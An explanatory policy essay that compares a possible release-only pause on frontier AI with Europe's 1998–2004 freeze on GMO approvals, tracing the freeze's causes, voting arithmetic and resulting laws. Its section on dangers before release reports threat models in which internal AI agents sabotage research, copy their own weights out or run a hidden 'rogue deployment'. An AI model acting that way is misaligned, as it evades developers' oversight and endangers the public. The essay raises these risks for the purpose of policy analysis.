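# What a deployment-only moratorium on frontier AI could achieve, judged by Europe's GMO approval freeze

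## What would a deployment-only moratorium on frontier AI stop?

A deployment-only moratorium on frontier AI, or release pause, would stop developers from releasing new AI models but let them keep training models, studying them and using them in-house. A development pause would also stop or limit training. The European Union had something close to a release pause on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) between October 1998 and May 2004, when it approved no new GMOs for its market but research and outdoor trials stayed legal.

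Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set of models it covers changes every few months. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) defines it by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. A moratorium would need a more precise definition, because a company has to know whether its next model is covered.

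### The stages of a model's life

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, developers pre-train a model by running billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound through it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They alternate between refining and testing until the model meets their specification.

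Under a deployment-only moratorium, a company could still use a new model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal deployment and stresses how much it can differ from what customers get. Staff often use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. The company may let it read private code, run programs on company servers and launch training runs for other models. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reported that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. So internal use is production work, including work on the next model.

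Developers can give outsiders more or less access to a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) covers gradual release, release limited to approved users, and hosted access, in which customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers without getting a copy of it. General release opens the hosted model to anyone. An open-weight release goes furthest, because the developer publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters) and anyone can download and run them. Nobody can recall an open-weight model afterwards, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily.

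A release pause would stop limited release, general release and open-weight release. Training, testing and internal use would carry on.

Any moratorium would have to settle some borderline cases. One is whether a safety institute may examine an unreleased model, since the institute is not the developer, a customer or the public. Another is when an update counts as a new model, since developers keep adjusting models that are already on sale. A loose rule on updates could make the moratorium ineffective.

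### The stages of a GM crop

European law already regulated GM crops in stages when the freeze began. The main law, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), followed what its preamble calls the "step by step" principle. A company could reduce a GMO's containment and increase the scale of its release only gradually, and only if evaluation of the earlier steps showed that the next one could go ahead.

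Laboratory work came first, in containment, and a separate directive covered modified micro-organisms. The next stage was the field trial, an experimental planting outdoors. The company sent the national authority a technical dossier and a statement of the risks. The authority had 90 days to answer, and the company could plant only with its written consent. After the trial, the company had to report any results relevant to health or the environment.

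Market approval involved every member state. A company applied in one of them, using its trial data. If that state's authority was favourable, the application went to the European Commission (the EU's executive) and all the other member states, which had 60 days to object. If an objection stood, the member states' representatives voted at EU level. A successful applicant could sell throughout the EU, but only for the uses listed in the consent. Of the 22 applications pending in January 2004, 11 were only for import and processing, not for growing the crop in Europe, according to Times Higher Education's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004), a reprint of a Commission memo.

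The freeze stopped only market approval, not the stages before it. The EU authorised 18 GMOs for commercial release between 1991 and October 1998, then no more under the 1990 directive. When a new directive replaced that law in October 2002, 13 applications were still waiting. Another Commission memo, Times Higher Education's *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU* (2004), gives these figures and confirms that consent for experimental plantings remained with national authorities. GMOs approved earlier stayed legal, apart from national "safeguard" bans on some of them. Grain from one modified maize, Bt11, had held an import authorisation since 1998 and went into animal feed, oil, flour and syrup throughout the freeze, according to the European Commission's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004).

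The freeze ended on 19 May 2004, when the Commission authorised a sweetcorn from the same Bt11 line for import and sale but not for growing. The decision fell to the Commission because national ministers could not reach the qualified majority (a weighted majority of member states' votes) needed to accept or reject it, as Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004) reported. By then the EU had adopted stricter GMO rules. European farmers still grew few GM crops in the years that followed. In 2018 they grew them on roughly 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

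No EU body ever formally adopted the freeze, so people also call it the de facto moratorium, and sources date it differently. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case summary from the US trade representative's office, reports that a World Trade Organization panel found a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003. The end date is just the month the panel was set up.

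The two sets of stages line up roughly like this:

| Frontier AI model | Would a release pause stop it? | Nearest stage for a GM crop | Did the GMO freeze stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No | Laboratory work | No |
| Testing | No | Field trial | No |
| Internal use | No | None | Not applicable |
| Limited release | Yes | Approval for import and processing only | Yes |
| General release of a hosted model | Yes | Approval for sale as food or feed | Yes |
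| Open-weight release | Yes | Approval for cultivation | Yes |
| Models or crops already on the market | No | GMOs with approval from before October 1998 | No, apart from national bans |

Releasing a model's weights is more like cultivating a GMO crop than it may seem. The preamble to the 1990 directive gives the reason for regulating GMOs, which is that living organisms can reproduce, cross national frontiers and have effects that may be irreversible. Tinned sweetcorn does none of these things, and neither does a model that stays on its developer's servers.

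The comparison fails in the row for internal use. A field trial tests a maize variety but does not help to design the next one, whereas a model used internally can help to build its successor. The directive defined "placing on the market" as supplying a product or making it available to third parties, which is almost exactly the line between internal and external deployment. An AI law with the same wording would let a company use its strongest model in-house at any scale, but would bar it from giving outside safety testers access.

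### Why use this precedent at all?

Advocates of an AI pause drew on the GMO case early. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study of the protests against GM crops, asked whether similar protests could bring about a US-led pause in AI development. It lists the similarities between the two technologies. Both promised large profits to powerful companies, and worldwide sales of GM seed rose from roughly $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Critics and developers disagreed sharply about the risks, and GM crops had produced no disaster on the scale of the Fukushima nuclear accident to settle the dispute. GM technology was also general, at least within farming, and could be used on maize, oilseed rape, sugar beet, soybeans, cotton and rice.

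Europe's GMO approval freeze resembles a pause on releasing AI models more closely than the pause protesters wanted in 2023, which would have covered the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Europe halted sales of new GM crops for five and a half years but never stopped anyone from developing them. The freeze is therefore a rare chance to see how halting sales while leaving research legal affects companies, laboratories and regulators.

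The differences are large, though:

- GM crops had little geopolitical weight, whereas many people describe AI as an arms race between the United States and China.
- Shoppers gained little from GM food beyond slightly lower prices, whereas almost a billion people were already using general-purpose AI for work and study by early 2026.
- A field trial takes a growing season, whereas a company can modify an internal model continuously.
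- A crop cannot speed up crop science, whereas AI models already do a good deal of the work of building their successors.
- EU law required approval before sale, so member states could create a freeze just by withholding votes, whereas a government with no such requirement for AI would have to legislate first.

### Dangers after release and dangers before it

A release pause can delay dangers that arise when customers use new models. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Economic disruption also depends on wide use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations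 such as writing. A release pause would hold dangers like these near the level that existing models allow, but would not remove them, because those models would stay on sale.

Other dangers can arise before any customer sees the model. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes them. Someone may steal the model's weights and use them without safeguards. Employees may secretly misuse the model. An AI agent (a system that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision) may pursue goals nobody intended, and could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company. A halt to sales would prevent none of this. METR adds that a company can end the risk from users by taking a model offline, but someone could still steal the weights of a model it has trained.

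These concerns have become less hypothetical. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

Internal use also sets the pace of later development. Kwon and Casper describe it as "upstream" of release, because a company that uses its best model to speed up research is determining what it will be able to sell next year. A year-long release pause would therefore end with stronger unreleased models than it began with, perhaps much stronger.

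### When is the time usable?

Delay is not worth much in itself. A halt buys usable time if it meets three tests.

People mostly feared what would happen when Europeans ate GM crops or farmers planted them widely. Both required market approval, so the freeze could delay the feared harms, whatever the scientific merit of those fears. Only some of the dangers of frontier AI depend on release, so the effect of a release pause has to be judged separately for each danger.

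**Did someone have the authority and the means to build oversight?** Europe had national authorities, scientific committees and a legislature that could rewrite the rules. It could also follow research during the freeze, because companies had to report every field trial and the Commission passed summaries to all member states. AI regulators would start with less. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference assessment, which ran to August 2026, had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators cannot independently find out which systems exist inside a company or what they can do. California and New York have passed laws that make developers report on internal use, but only in summaries. Outsiders learn most about a model once it is on sale, from users, researchers and journalists, and a release pause would cut off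 that information. Unless the pause came with a right to inspect, regulators could finish it knowing less about the newest models than they would have known without it.

The GMO freeze had at least a rough condition for ending it. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the freeze as a political decision to give no more approvals until the EU had a new and more rigorous system in place. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a tighter condition for AI, under which developers would stop when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities and resume only once they had reached set safety thresholds. Their pause also covers training, but the same kind of condition could govern a pause on release alone. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that a system of restraint needs a way to let work proceed as well as a way to stop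 it. He also thinks advocates can set the bar for restarting too high, for instance by asking for something like a formal proof of safety, because waiting also does harm. People go on dying of things that safe and very capable AI might prevent, and other threats to civilisation continue.

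## Why did Europe stop approving GMOs in 1998?

Europe stopped approving GMOs because enough governments turned against new approvals to deny them a majority in the Council, where the member states' ministers vote. That alone would not have produced a freeze, because the Commission could legally approve a GMO when ministers could not agree, as it did in December 1996 for a maize called Bt-176. The dispute over that approval lasted for years, and the Commission did not overrule the ministers again between their declarations of June 1999 and the end of the freeze.

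### The approval procedure

The 1990 directive of the Council of the European Communities gave the country where a company applied 90 days to reject the application or forward it with a favourable opinion. Other member states that objected had to give reasons. If the countries could not settle an objection among themselves, the decision moved to EU level:

1. The Commission drafted a decision and put it to a committee of the member states' representatives, who cast weighted votes.
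2. If a qualified majority backed the draft, the Commission adopted it.
3. If the committee opposed the draft or could not agree on an opinion, the Commission had to send a proposal to the Council.
4. The ministers could adopt the proposal by a qualified majority, but they could reject it only unanimously.
5. If the ministers had done neither after three months, the Commission adopted the proposal itself.

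The member states had 87 votes in total, ranging from ten each for France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom to two for Luxembourg. A qualified majority was 62.

On paper, this made approval the default. Under the last step of the directive, the Commission "shall" adopt the measure, so a deadlock should have ended in approval. Even if 14 of the 15 governments were opposed, they could not legally prevent it.

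Under Article 16 of the directive, the safeguard clause, a government could provisionally ban an approved GMO on its own territory if it had "justifiable reasons" to think the product was a risk to health or the environment. The EU then had three months to decide the matter.

### Bt-176

Bt-176 maize was the first major crop for which a company sought full commercial release in the EU, according to *Swings and roundabouts* (Marris, 2000), a history of French GMO policy. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, which became part of Novartis in 1996, had given the maize a gene for a toxin that kills the European corn borer, an insect pest. The maize also had a gene for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin. Scientists had needed this gene as a marker in the laboratory, but it had no use in the plant, and it later became one of the main objections to the crop.

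Ciba-Geigy applied in France for approval of its genetically modified maize in November 1994. France supported the application and forwarded it in March 1995, and seven member states objected. BioCentury's *'Mad Cow' fallout hits corn* (1996) reported that the maize won a simple majority in committee in April 1996, which was not enough. When environment ministers voted two months later, France was the only country in favour, with thirteen against and one abstaining. New science is unlikely to explain this result, because Austria sent the Commission its new evidence on the maize only after the June vote.

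The Commission could now approve the maize, since the ministers had not been unanimous, but it hesitated. According to European Voice (1996), the prospect of overruling so many governments had set off a heated debate about a "democratic deficit" in the EU. Ritt Bjerregaard, the environment commissioner, asked three scientific committees to look at the maize again. They found no risk to human or animal health, and the Commission approved it on 18 December. By then, ships carrying GM maize from the United States were waiting to unload in European ports.

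In April 1997 the European Parliament condemned the decision by 407 votes to 2. Its members claimed that the Commission's minutes showed it had put commercial pressure ahead of health and the environment.

France had sponsored the maize, and its agriculture minister signed the consent on 4 February 1997. Eight days later the prime minister, Alain Juppé, refused to let French farmers grow it, though people could still import, sell and eat it. Axel Kahn, who chaired the expert committee that had recommended the maize, resigned the next day and told European Voice (1997) that his credibility with European colleagues had been "reduced to zero". A new left-wing government that included the Greens allowed cultivation that November. In September 1998 France's highest administrative court suspended the permission, partly because it accepted the argument that the government had not properly applied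 the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act against a possible serious harm before the science is settled.

Marris argues that these reversals did much to create the controversy they were meant to calm. Her evidence is mostly from France, which had been the main sponsor of GM crops in the EU before it changed sides. Companies had filed nine of the first 15 EU applications for commercial release in France, and the country had hosted over 30% of the EU's field trials.

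### Why governments changed their minds

In March 1996, after years of official assurances that British beef was safe, the British government announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people. BSE had nothing to do with GM crops, and scientists complained when people compared the two. Marris thinks the scientists misunderstood the comparison. In focus groups in several countries, people brought up BSE as an example of how such affairs usually go: experts cannot foresee every harm, economic interests take priority while the facts are uncertain, and action comes late.

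The distrust lasted into 2002. In a survey that year, cited in the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *U.S. vs. EU* (2005), 14% of Europeans trusted national public bodies to tell the truth about biotechnology, while 46% trusted environmental groups and 49% trusted consumer organisations.

The first American GM soy arrived in Europe in November 1996, eight months after the BSE announcement. GM beans made up only about 2% of that year's US harvest, but traders had mixed them, unlabelled, with the rest. More than half of all processed foods contained soy. Activists blockaded ships and warehouses in French ports, and Greenpeace argued that GM food was reaching people without their consent. The EU adopted labelling rules in January 1997, but these left out the soy and maize it had already approved, which made up most of the GM food on sale. It did not close that gap until May 1998.

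Austria announced a safeguard ban on Bt-176 in January 1997, and Luxembourg and Italy followed. Austria and Luxembourg objected to the antibiotic marker gene. In February, a British minister told Parliament that these two countries' bans were illegal without new safety information, and that neither country had provided any (Hansard, 1997). The EU's scientific committees also found the bans unjustified. But national ministers refused to decide the matter (Tiberghien and Papic, 2006, *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU*), and in September the Commission demanded that the three countries drop their bans. It could have taken legal action but chose not to. Austria and Luxembourg were still blocking approved GMOs in 2005, under a clause that gave the EU three months to decide on a ban.

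Other governments could see that defying an EU approval had few consequences. Greece and Germany later introduced their own bans. France banned two kinds of oilseed rape in November 1998 and also refused to sign the final consent for products it had sponsored itself. In March 2000, when the freeze was well under way, the European Court of Justice ruled that a country in France's position had to sign unless it had new information about a risk.

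Supermarkets then began dropping GM ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, did so in March 1998, and most large chains had followed by the spring of 1999. Monsanto, the American company that developed the GM soy, ran a $1.6 million advertising campaign in Britain and France in 1998. The share of British consumers with a negative view of GMOs rose from 44% before the campaign to 51% after it. The withdrawals probably reinforced the freeze more than they caused it, since the last approvals were in 1998 and most withdrawals came later. But they did show ministers that there was little demand for the products being blocked.

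Green parties were also entering national governments. Dominique Voynet, the Green leader, became France's environment minister in 1997, and Jürgen Trittin, another Green, held the same post in Germany by 1999. Their influence had limits, as when Voynet's government allowed farmers to grow Bt-176, which the previous centre-right government had forbidden. Her position improved in June 1999, when her party won 10% of the French vote in the European elections, less than two weeks before the ministers met to discuss GMOs.

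The surveys show how much opinion varied between countries. The figures on perceived risk come from *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop.

| Country | Saw a serious health hazard, 1995 | Saw a serious risk in food, late 1990s | Opposed, 1996 | Opposed, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85% | 65% | – | – |
| Austria | 60% | 69% | – | – |
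| Germany | 57% | 50% | – | – |
| Netherlands | 48% | – | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 39% | 33% | 51% |
| France | 38% | – | 46% | 65% |
| Greece | – | – | 51% | 81% |
| United States | 21% | 14% | – | – |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the questions differed, but a majority of Swedes, Austrians and Germans were already worried in 1995, before BSE became a European crisis and before any GM soy arrived. The change after 1996 came in countries that had been fairly relaxed, including France and Britain. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural biotechnology and public attitudes in the European Union*, found that Europeans kept supporting medical uses of biotechnology while they turned against GM food, so they were not rejecting genetic engineering in general.

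### The declarations of June 1999

Approvals stopped before anyone announced a freeze. In April 1998 the EU approved its last GM crops before the freeze, and in October it authorised two GM carnations, according to Enviweb's *Chronology of EU Moves on Gene Crops and Foods*, a republished Reuters report. This is why some accounts date the freeze from April and others from October.

On 24 and 25 June 1999 the environment ministers met in Luxembourg to revise the 1990 directive. France and Greece wanted a formal moratorium but did not get one. Twelve of the 15 governments signed one of two declarations, which eu.dk's *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) prints in full. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules for labelling GMOs and tracing them through the food chain.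 Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden used milder words but set an arguably harder condition, that they would not authorise any GMO until it was shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment.

| Position in June 1999 | Governments and their votes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend new authorisations | France 10, Italy 10, Greece 5, Denmark 3, Luxembourg 2 | 30 |
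| No authorisation without proof of no harm | Germany 10, Spain 8, Belgium 5, Netherlands 5, Austria 4, Sweden 4, Finland 3 | 39 |
| Signed neither declaration | United Kingdom 10, Portugal 5, Ireland 3 | 18 |

A qualified majority required 62 of the 87 votes, so any group holding 26 could block one. The five governments that wanted a suspension held 30. Abstentions had the same effect as votes against. When the committee voted in December 2003 on the sweetcorn whose approval eventually ended the freeze, the count was 33 in favour, 29 against and 25 abstaining, according to Times Higher Education, which left the proposal 29 votes short.

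But the five governments' 30 votes could only produce a deadlock, and under the directive a deadlock sent the decision back to the Commission. Rejection needed all 15 governments, and the United Kingdom, Portugal and Ireland had signed neither declaration. Marris points out that the Commission could still approve crops itself, as it had with Bt-176. Instead, in October 2001 it asked the member states to end the freeze, and they refused. The five governments' votes explain why ministers approved nothing, but the freeze also depended on the Commission not using its own power to approve.

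Tiberghien and Papic write that the Council "adopted a moratorium" in June 1999, but it formally agreed only on a revised directive. The British environment minister's account of the meeting, in Hansard (1999), covers the revision in detail and mentions no moratorium. edie's *EU*, a news report from the time, quotes sources close to the Council who thought an official moratorium was not legally possible. In 2002 a Commission spokeswoman also said there was no legal basis for the moratorium, adding "It is a political problem", according to *Chronology*, a Canadian list of events in the dispute. The lack of a legal act did not protect the EU when its trading partners challenged the freeze at the World Trade Organization.

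The declarations covered only new authorisations, so Europe kept importing American GM soy, which the EU had approved in 1996, throughout the freeze. US soybean exports to the EU fell, but the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology attributes this mostly to cheaper soy from countries such as Brazil. US maize exports did worse because shipments mixed approved varieties with unapproved ones.

### Rival explanations

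*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* makes a strong case that protectionism doesn't explain the freeze, though the paper is also promoting a rival theory. The American share of Europe's maize imports fell from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999, costing US exporters about $200 million a year, but the paper finds hardly any Europeans who gained. Europe already grew nearly all the maize it needed. It grew only 6 to 12% of its soy, so restricting imports mainly threatened to raise feed prices for its own livestock farmers. France's main farmers' union and seed industry had both supported Bt maize, and European companies such as Novartis, AgrEvo and Zeneca also lost sales.

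Consumer distrust explains the timing much better, and officials more or less admitted its importance. David Byrne, the EU's commissioner for health, said in 2002: "This is not a public health issue; this is a consumer choice issue." But distrust does not explain why Europe responded with a freeze. Tiberghien and Papic describe how Japan's government came under similar pressure in the late 1990s and adopted strict safety and labelling rules without disrupting its trade with the United States and Canada.

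They argue that EU institutions had too little legitimacy to get a contested decision accepted. The procedure made ministers disagree in public and then let the Commission overrule them, which discredited the result. Much of their evidence comes from 2004 to 2006, after the freeze. But they call Bt-176 the final straw for the old system, and the events of 1996 and 1997 fit their account well.

The workshop paper puts more weight on competition between governments, which it calls a "race toward the top". Once Austria had banned a crop, ministers elsewhere had to explain to their own voters why they had not, and every national ban made the other fourteen governments discuss the subject again. This helps explain how France went from sole supporter to leading opponent in three years. This explanation is hard to separate from the legitimacy argument, though, because national bans could spread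 only if the Commission was too weak to enforce its own approvals.

Distrust gave governments a reason to stop approving GMOs, and the EU's procedures made it easy. Governments only had to withhold their votes, without passing a law, persuading a majority or taking responsibility for a ban. The European Commission, the only body that could have overruled them, had faced a severe backlash the last time it did so.

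### Are the same causes present for AI?

The 2023 study of whether GM-style protests could win an American pause on AI examined many of the same causes. Its author spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and surveyed six expert historians, then spent about ten more hours on research into social movements. The author disclosed having taken part in AI protests and was less confident about the lessons for AI than about the history. The study was small, and its main conclusion was unwelcome to other AI protesters. It found that a pause was unlikely in the short run, mainly because the protesters had no political allies in power.

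The study also looked for an AI equivalent of BSE. It counted BSE as a "trigger event", which changes public opinion quickly and need not involve the technology itself. The other trigger events for GMOs were the arrival of the first GM crops and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in February 1997. AI had had no such event by 2023. Even the release of ChatGPT had made people more aware of AI without clearly making them more hostile.

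Anti-GM campaigners could also work through supermarkets, because a few chains decided what most people could buy. AI has no real counterpart to those chains. The study gave three reasons why boycotts would fail: AI companies were not chasing short-term profit, people used AI for too many different things, and many models were free. The first reason has probably weakened as the companies have come to depend more on paying customers, but the other two still hold.

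National bans would also be harder to use. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over privacy, downloads of virtual private networks, which let users hide their location, rose by 400%. Dockers can refuse to unload a shipment of maize, but they can't stop people from reaching a hosted model over the internet. The study also predicted that the EU's AI Act would stop member states from setting stricter rules for the most capable models, which would rule out the approach Austria took in 1997.

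Of the causes of Europe's freeze, public worry is the one most clearly present for AI. In 2023 about 45% of Americans thought AI could cause human extinction, and more than half supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities in both parties. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These figures are at least as high as those for GM food in most of Europe in 1999. How strongly people feel is less clear. Fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue in 2023, but Medicare and Social Security scored no better, according to the same study, so the measure may not be very informative.

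A pause on AI still has few political allies, and so far none has played the role that Voynet played in the GMO freeze. The 2023 study could not identify any policymaker who clearly backed a pause, and it noted that politicians who took the danger seriously might even want to go faster, for fear that China would get there first. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted his country to build AI capability faster. European leaders were also seeking more AI capability in November 2026, when Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told them that Europe planned seven large AI computing centres at a cost of about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026).

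The largest difference is that shoppers lost almost nothing by opposing GM food, whereas many people would lose AI tools they already use. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and any politician who proposes to take AI away from them will struggle to win support.

A release pause would let people keep the models they already use, just as Europeans kept eating products made from the soy approved in 1996. The 2023 study makes a similar point about a pause on training, which would not affect existing systems, and reports that Americans who used AI more often were more worried about it. A release pause might therefore win voters' support more easily than the number of AI users suggests, at least at first. Support would be harder to keep if customers in other countries were getting better models.

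## What rules did the freeze produce, and did they restart approvals?

By May 2004 the EU had rewritten most of its GMO law, and the labelling and tracing rules that five governments had demanded in June 1999 were in force. Approvals did restart, but because the Commission went back to approving products itself when ministers deadlocked, which it had avoided since the row over Bt-176. Most of the governments that had asked for stricter rules did not vote for the first product to carry the new labels. Since then the EU has regularly approved GM products for import, but almost none for European farmers to grow.

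### The laws in order

The Commission published non-binding guidance on the precautionary principle in February 2000. Regulators could invoke the principle only after a preliminary scientific evaluation gave reasonable grounds for concern. Their measures had to be proportionate and consistent with how they treated similar products. They also had to weigh the drawbacks of acting against those of not acting, and review the measures as new data arrived. The freeze did badly on these tests because it covered every new GMO, whatever scientists had concluded about each one, and had no review date.

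The first of the new laws, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), replaced the 1990 directive on 17 October 2002. It kept the step-by-step principle and left field trials to national authorities. Times Higher Education lists the main changes:

- Companies had to assess environmental risks by a common method, which covered indirect and delayed effects as well as immediate ones.
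- They had to monitor a GMO after it went on sale, including for long-term effects.
- A first approval could last no more than ten years.
- The Commission had to consult its scientific committees and the European Parliament, and the public had a right to information about each application.
- Ministers could reject a proposal by a qualified majority and no longer had to be unanimous.

The change to the voting rule made rejection easier, but a deadlock still sent the decision back to the Commission.

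The directive also addressed an old complaint about Bt-176 maize, that it carried a gene for antibiotic resistance. It required governments to phase out antibiotic-resistance marker genes that might be harmful, by the end of 2004 in products on sale and by the end of 2008 in field trials. Companies had to renew approvals from the 1990s too, and some didn't apply. Syngenta, which had inherited Bt-176, let its approval lapse, and the Commission ordered the maize off the market in 2007.

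The new directive kept the broad definition of "placing on the market", but it exempts GMOs that a company hands over only for contained work or for an authorised field trial. A similar exemption in an AI release pause would let outside testers examine an unreleased model without the handover counting as a release.

Regulation 178/2002, of 28 January 2002, set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Until then, the committees that assessed GMOs had worked for the Commission, which also proposed the decisions. EFSA gave scientific advice from outside the Commission, but the Commission and the governments still made the decisions. Its scientific panels started work in May 2003, and that December it published a favourable opinion on NK603, a Monsanto maize. The regulation also added the precautionary principle to food law, but required that measures taken under it be provisional and that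 regulators review them within a reasonable time.

Two more regulations followed on 22 September 2003 and applied from 18 April 2004. Regulation 1829/2003 created a single authorisation route for GM food and feed. A company could submit one application covering food, feed and cultivation, and EFSA would assess all of it. The regulation also extended labelling to products such as refined oil, even when tests could find no modified DNA. Approved GM material was exempt from labelling only if it made up no more than 0.9% of an ingredient and its presence was accidental or unavoidable. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed needed no label. Regulation 1830/2003 required each business in the supply chain to record what GM material it received and pass the information to the next, so that labels could be based on records when tests could not detect GM material.

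Regulation 1829/2003 also closed a gap that had let companies sell some new foods made from GMOs while the freeze blocked new GMOs themselves. Under a 1997 law on novel foods, a company could sell food made from a GMO but no longer containing it by notifying the Commission that the food was "substantially equivalent" to an ordinary one. SeedQuest's *European Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn* (2004) lists six such products with dates between November 1999 and December 2002. They were oils from three kinds of GM oilseed rape and two of GM cotton, and a vitamin made with modified bacteria.

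| Date | Event | Months into the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | Commission proposes revising the 1990 directive | 8 months before |
| October 1998 | Last approvals before the freeze | 0 |
| June 1999 | Twelve governments sign declarations against new approvals | 8 |
| February 2000 | Commission's communication on precaution | 16 |
| November 2000 | Commission proposes a food safety authority | 25 |
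| March 2001 | Parliament and ministers adopt Directive 2001/18 | 29 |
| July 2001 | Commission proposes the labelling and traceability rules | 33 |
| January 2002 | Parliament and ministers adopt Regulation 178/2002 | 39 |
| October 2002 | Directive 2001/18 applies | 48 |
| May 2003 | EFSA's scientific panels start work | 55 |
| September 2003 | Parliament and ministers adopt Regulations 1829/2003 and 1830/2003 | 59 |
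| April 2004 | The two regulations apply | 66 |
| May 2004 | Commission approves Bt11 sweetcorn | 67 |

### How long the rules took

The next table shows how long each law took to go from the Commission's proposal to working in practice. It includes an environmental liability directive that governments asked for during the freeze.

| Law or body | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to operation | Total |
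|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2001/18 | 3 years 1 month | 1 year 7 months | 4 years 8 months |
| EFSA | 1 year 2 months | 1 year 4 months | 2 years 6 months |
| Labelling and traceability regulations | 2 years 2 months | 7 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Environmental liability directive | 2 years 3 months | 3 years | 5 years 3 months |

The quickest of these took two and a half years, even though the legislature had a decade of experience with GMO law and scientific committees were already at work. A two-year freeze that began on the day of the proposals would have ended before any of them was in operation.

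The freeze did not cause all of these changes. The Commission had reviewed the 1990 directive in December 1996 and proposed a new one before approvals stopped. The EU created EFSA mainly in response to BSE and other food scares, and would probably have done so even without GM crops. The labelling and traceability regulations are the clearest product of the freeze, because governments had made them a condition for lifting it. But the EU had been amending its labelling rules since 1997 and might have adopted something similar more slowly without the freeze.

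### The condition that kept growing

After the June 1999 declarations, the Commission took 25 months to propose the labelling and traceability rules. Parliament and ministers took another 26 months to adopt them, and the rules applied seven months later. More than two fifths of the total wait was for the Commission's proposal.

Meanwhile governments asked for more. Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, had said in July 2000 that the freeze was illegal and had expected it to end that year, but by December she no longer did. Reuters' *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001* (2000) reported that governments wanted proposals on labelling, tracing and companies' liability for environmental damage before they would consider restarting approvals. The five governments that wanted a suspension had not included liability in their declaration.

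Industry was more hopeful. Shortly before the European Parliament voted on the new directive in early 2001, Monsanto thought the first votes on new products might be months away, according to Just Food. In the same report, David Bowe, the member who steered the directive through Parliament, called the rules the toughest GMO laws in the world. France had already indicated that it would keep blocking licences for commercial growing whatever the directive contained, and Italy and Greece held similar views.

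When the directive took effect, the Commission said it had fulfilled its commitment to create the conditions for restarting approvals (Times Higher Education, *New GMO Directive taking effect today provides more transparent and effective system*, 2002). Environment ministers were still discussing the labelling and traceability proposals that day, and approvals did not restart for another 19 months.

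In fairness, the five governments that demanded labelling and traceability in 1999 still did not have them in 2002. The demand for liability rules is harder to defend as a real condition, since the freeze ended three years before those rules took effect. The seven governments that asked for proof of no adverse effect set a test no law could meet, because a law can require evidence about a crop but can't supply it.

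### How Bt11 ended the freeze

The application whose approval ended the freeze had been pending for longer than most of the new laws. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 May 2004* (2004) gives the dates. Novartis applied in the Netherlands on 11 February 1999 to sell Bt11 sweetcorn as food. The Dutch assessors took 15 months to conclude that it was as safe as ordinary sweetcorn. Other member states objected, so in December 2000 the Commission asked its Scientific Committee on Food for an opinion, and the committee agreed with the Dutch in April 2002.

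Another 20 months then passed before governments voted on the application. Some of that time probably went on testing a method for detecting the maize in food, which the new traceability system needed. The French food safety agency also raised concerns in November 2003, but the Commission concluded that they contained no new science. In December 2003 a committee of the member states failed to reach a qualified majority, and the Commission sent its proposal to the ministers in February 2004. Agriculture ministers discussed it on 26 April, but positions had not changed enough since the committee vote, according to Times Higher Education's *Genetically Modified Maize Bt 11* (2004). The Commission approved the sweetcorn on 19 May for ten years.

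The application took five years and three months, but the stage that ended the freeze, from the first vote to the Commission's approval, took just over five months. The approval came only a month after the labelling law began to apply. The most likely explanation is that the new rules gave the Commission political cover to use a power it had held all along.

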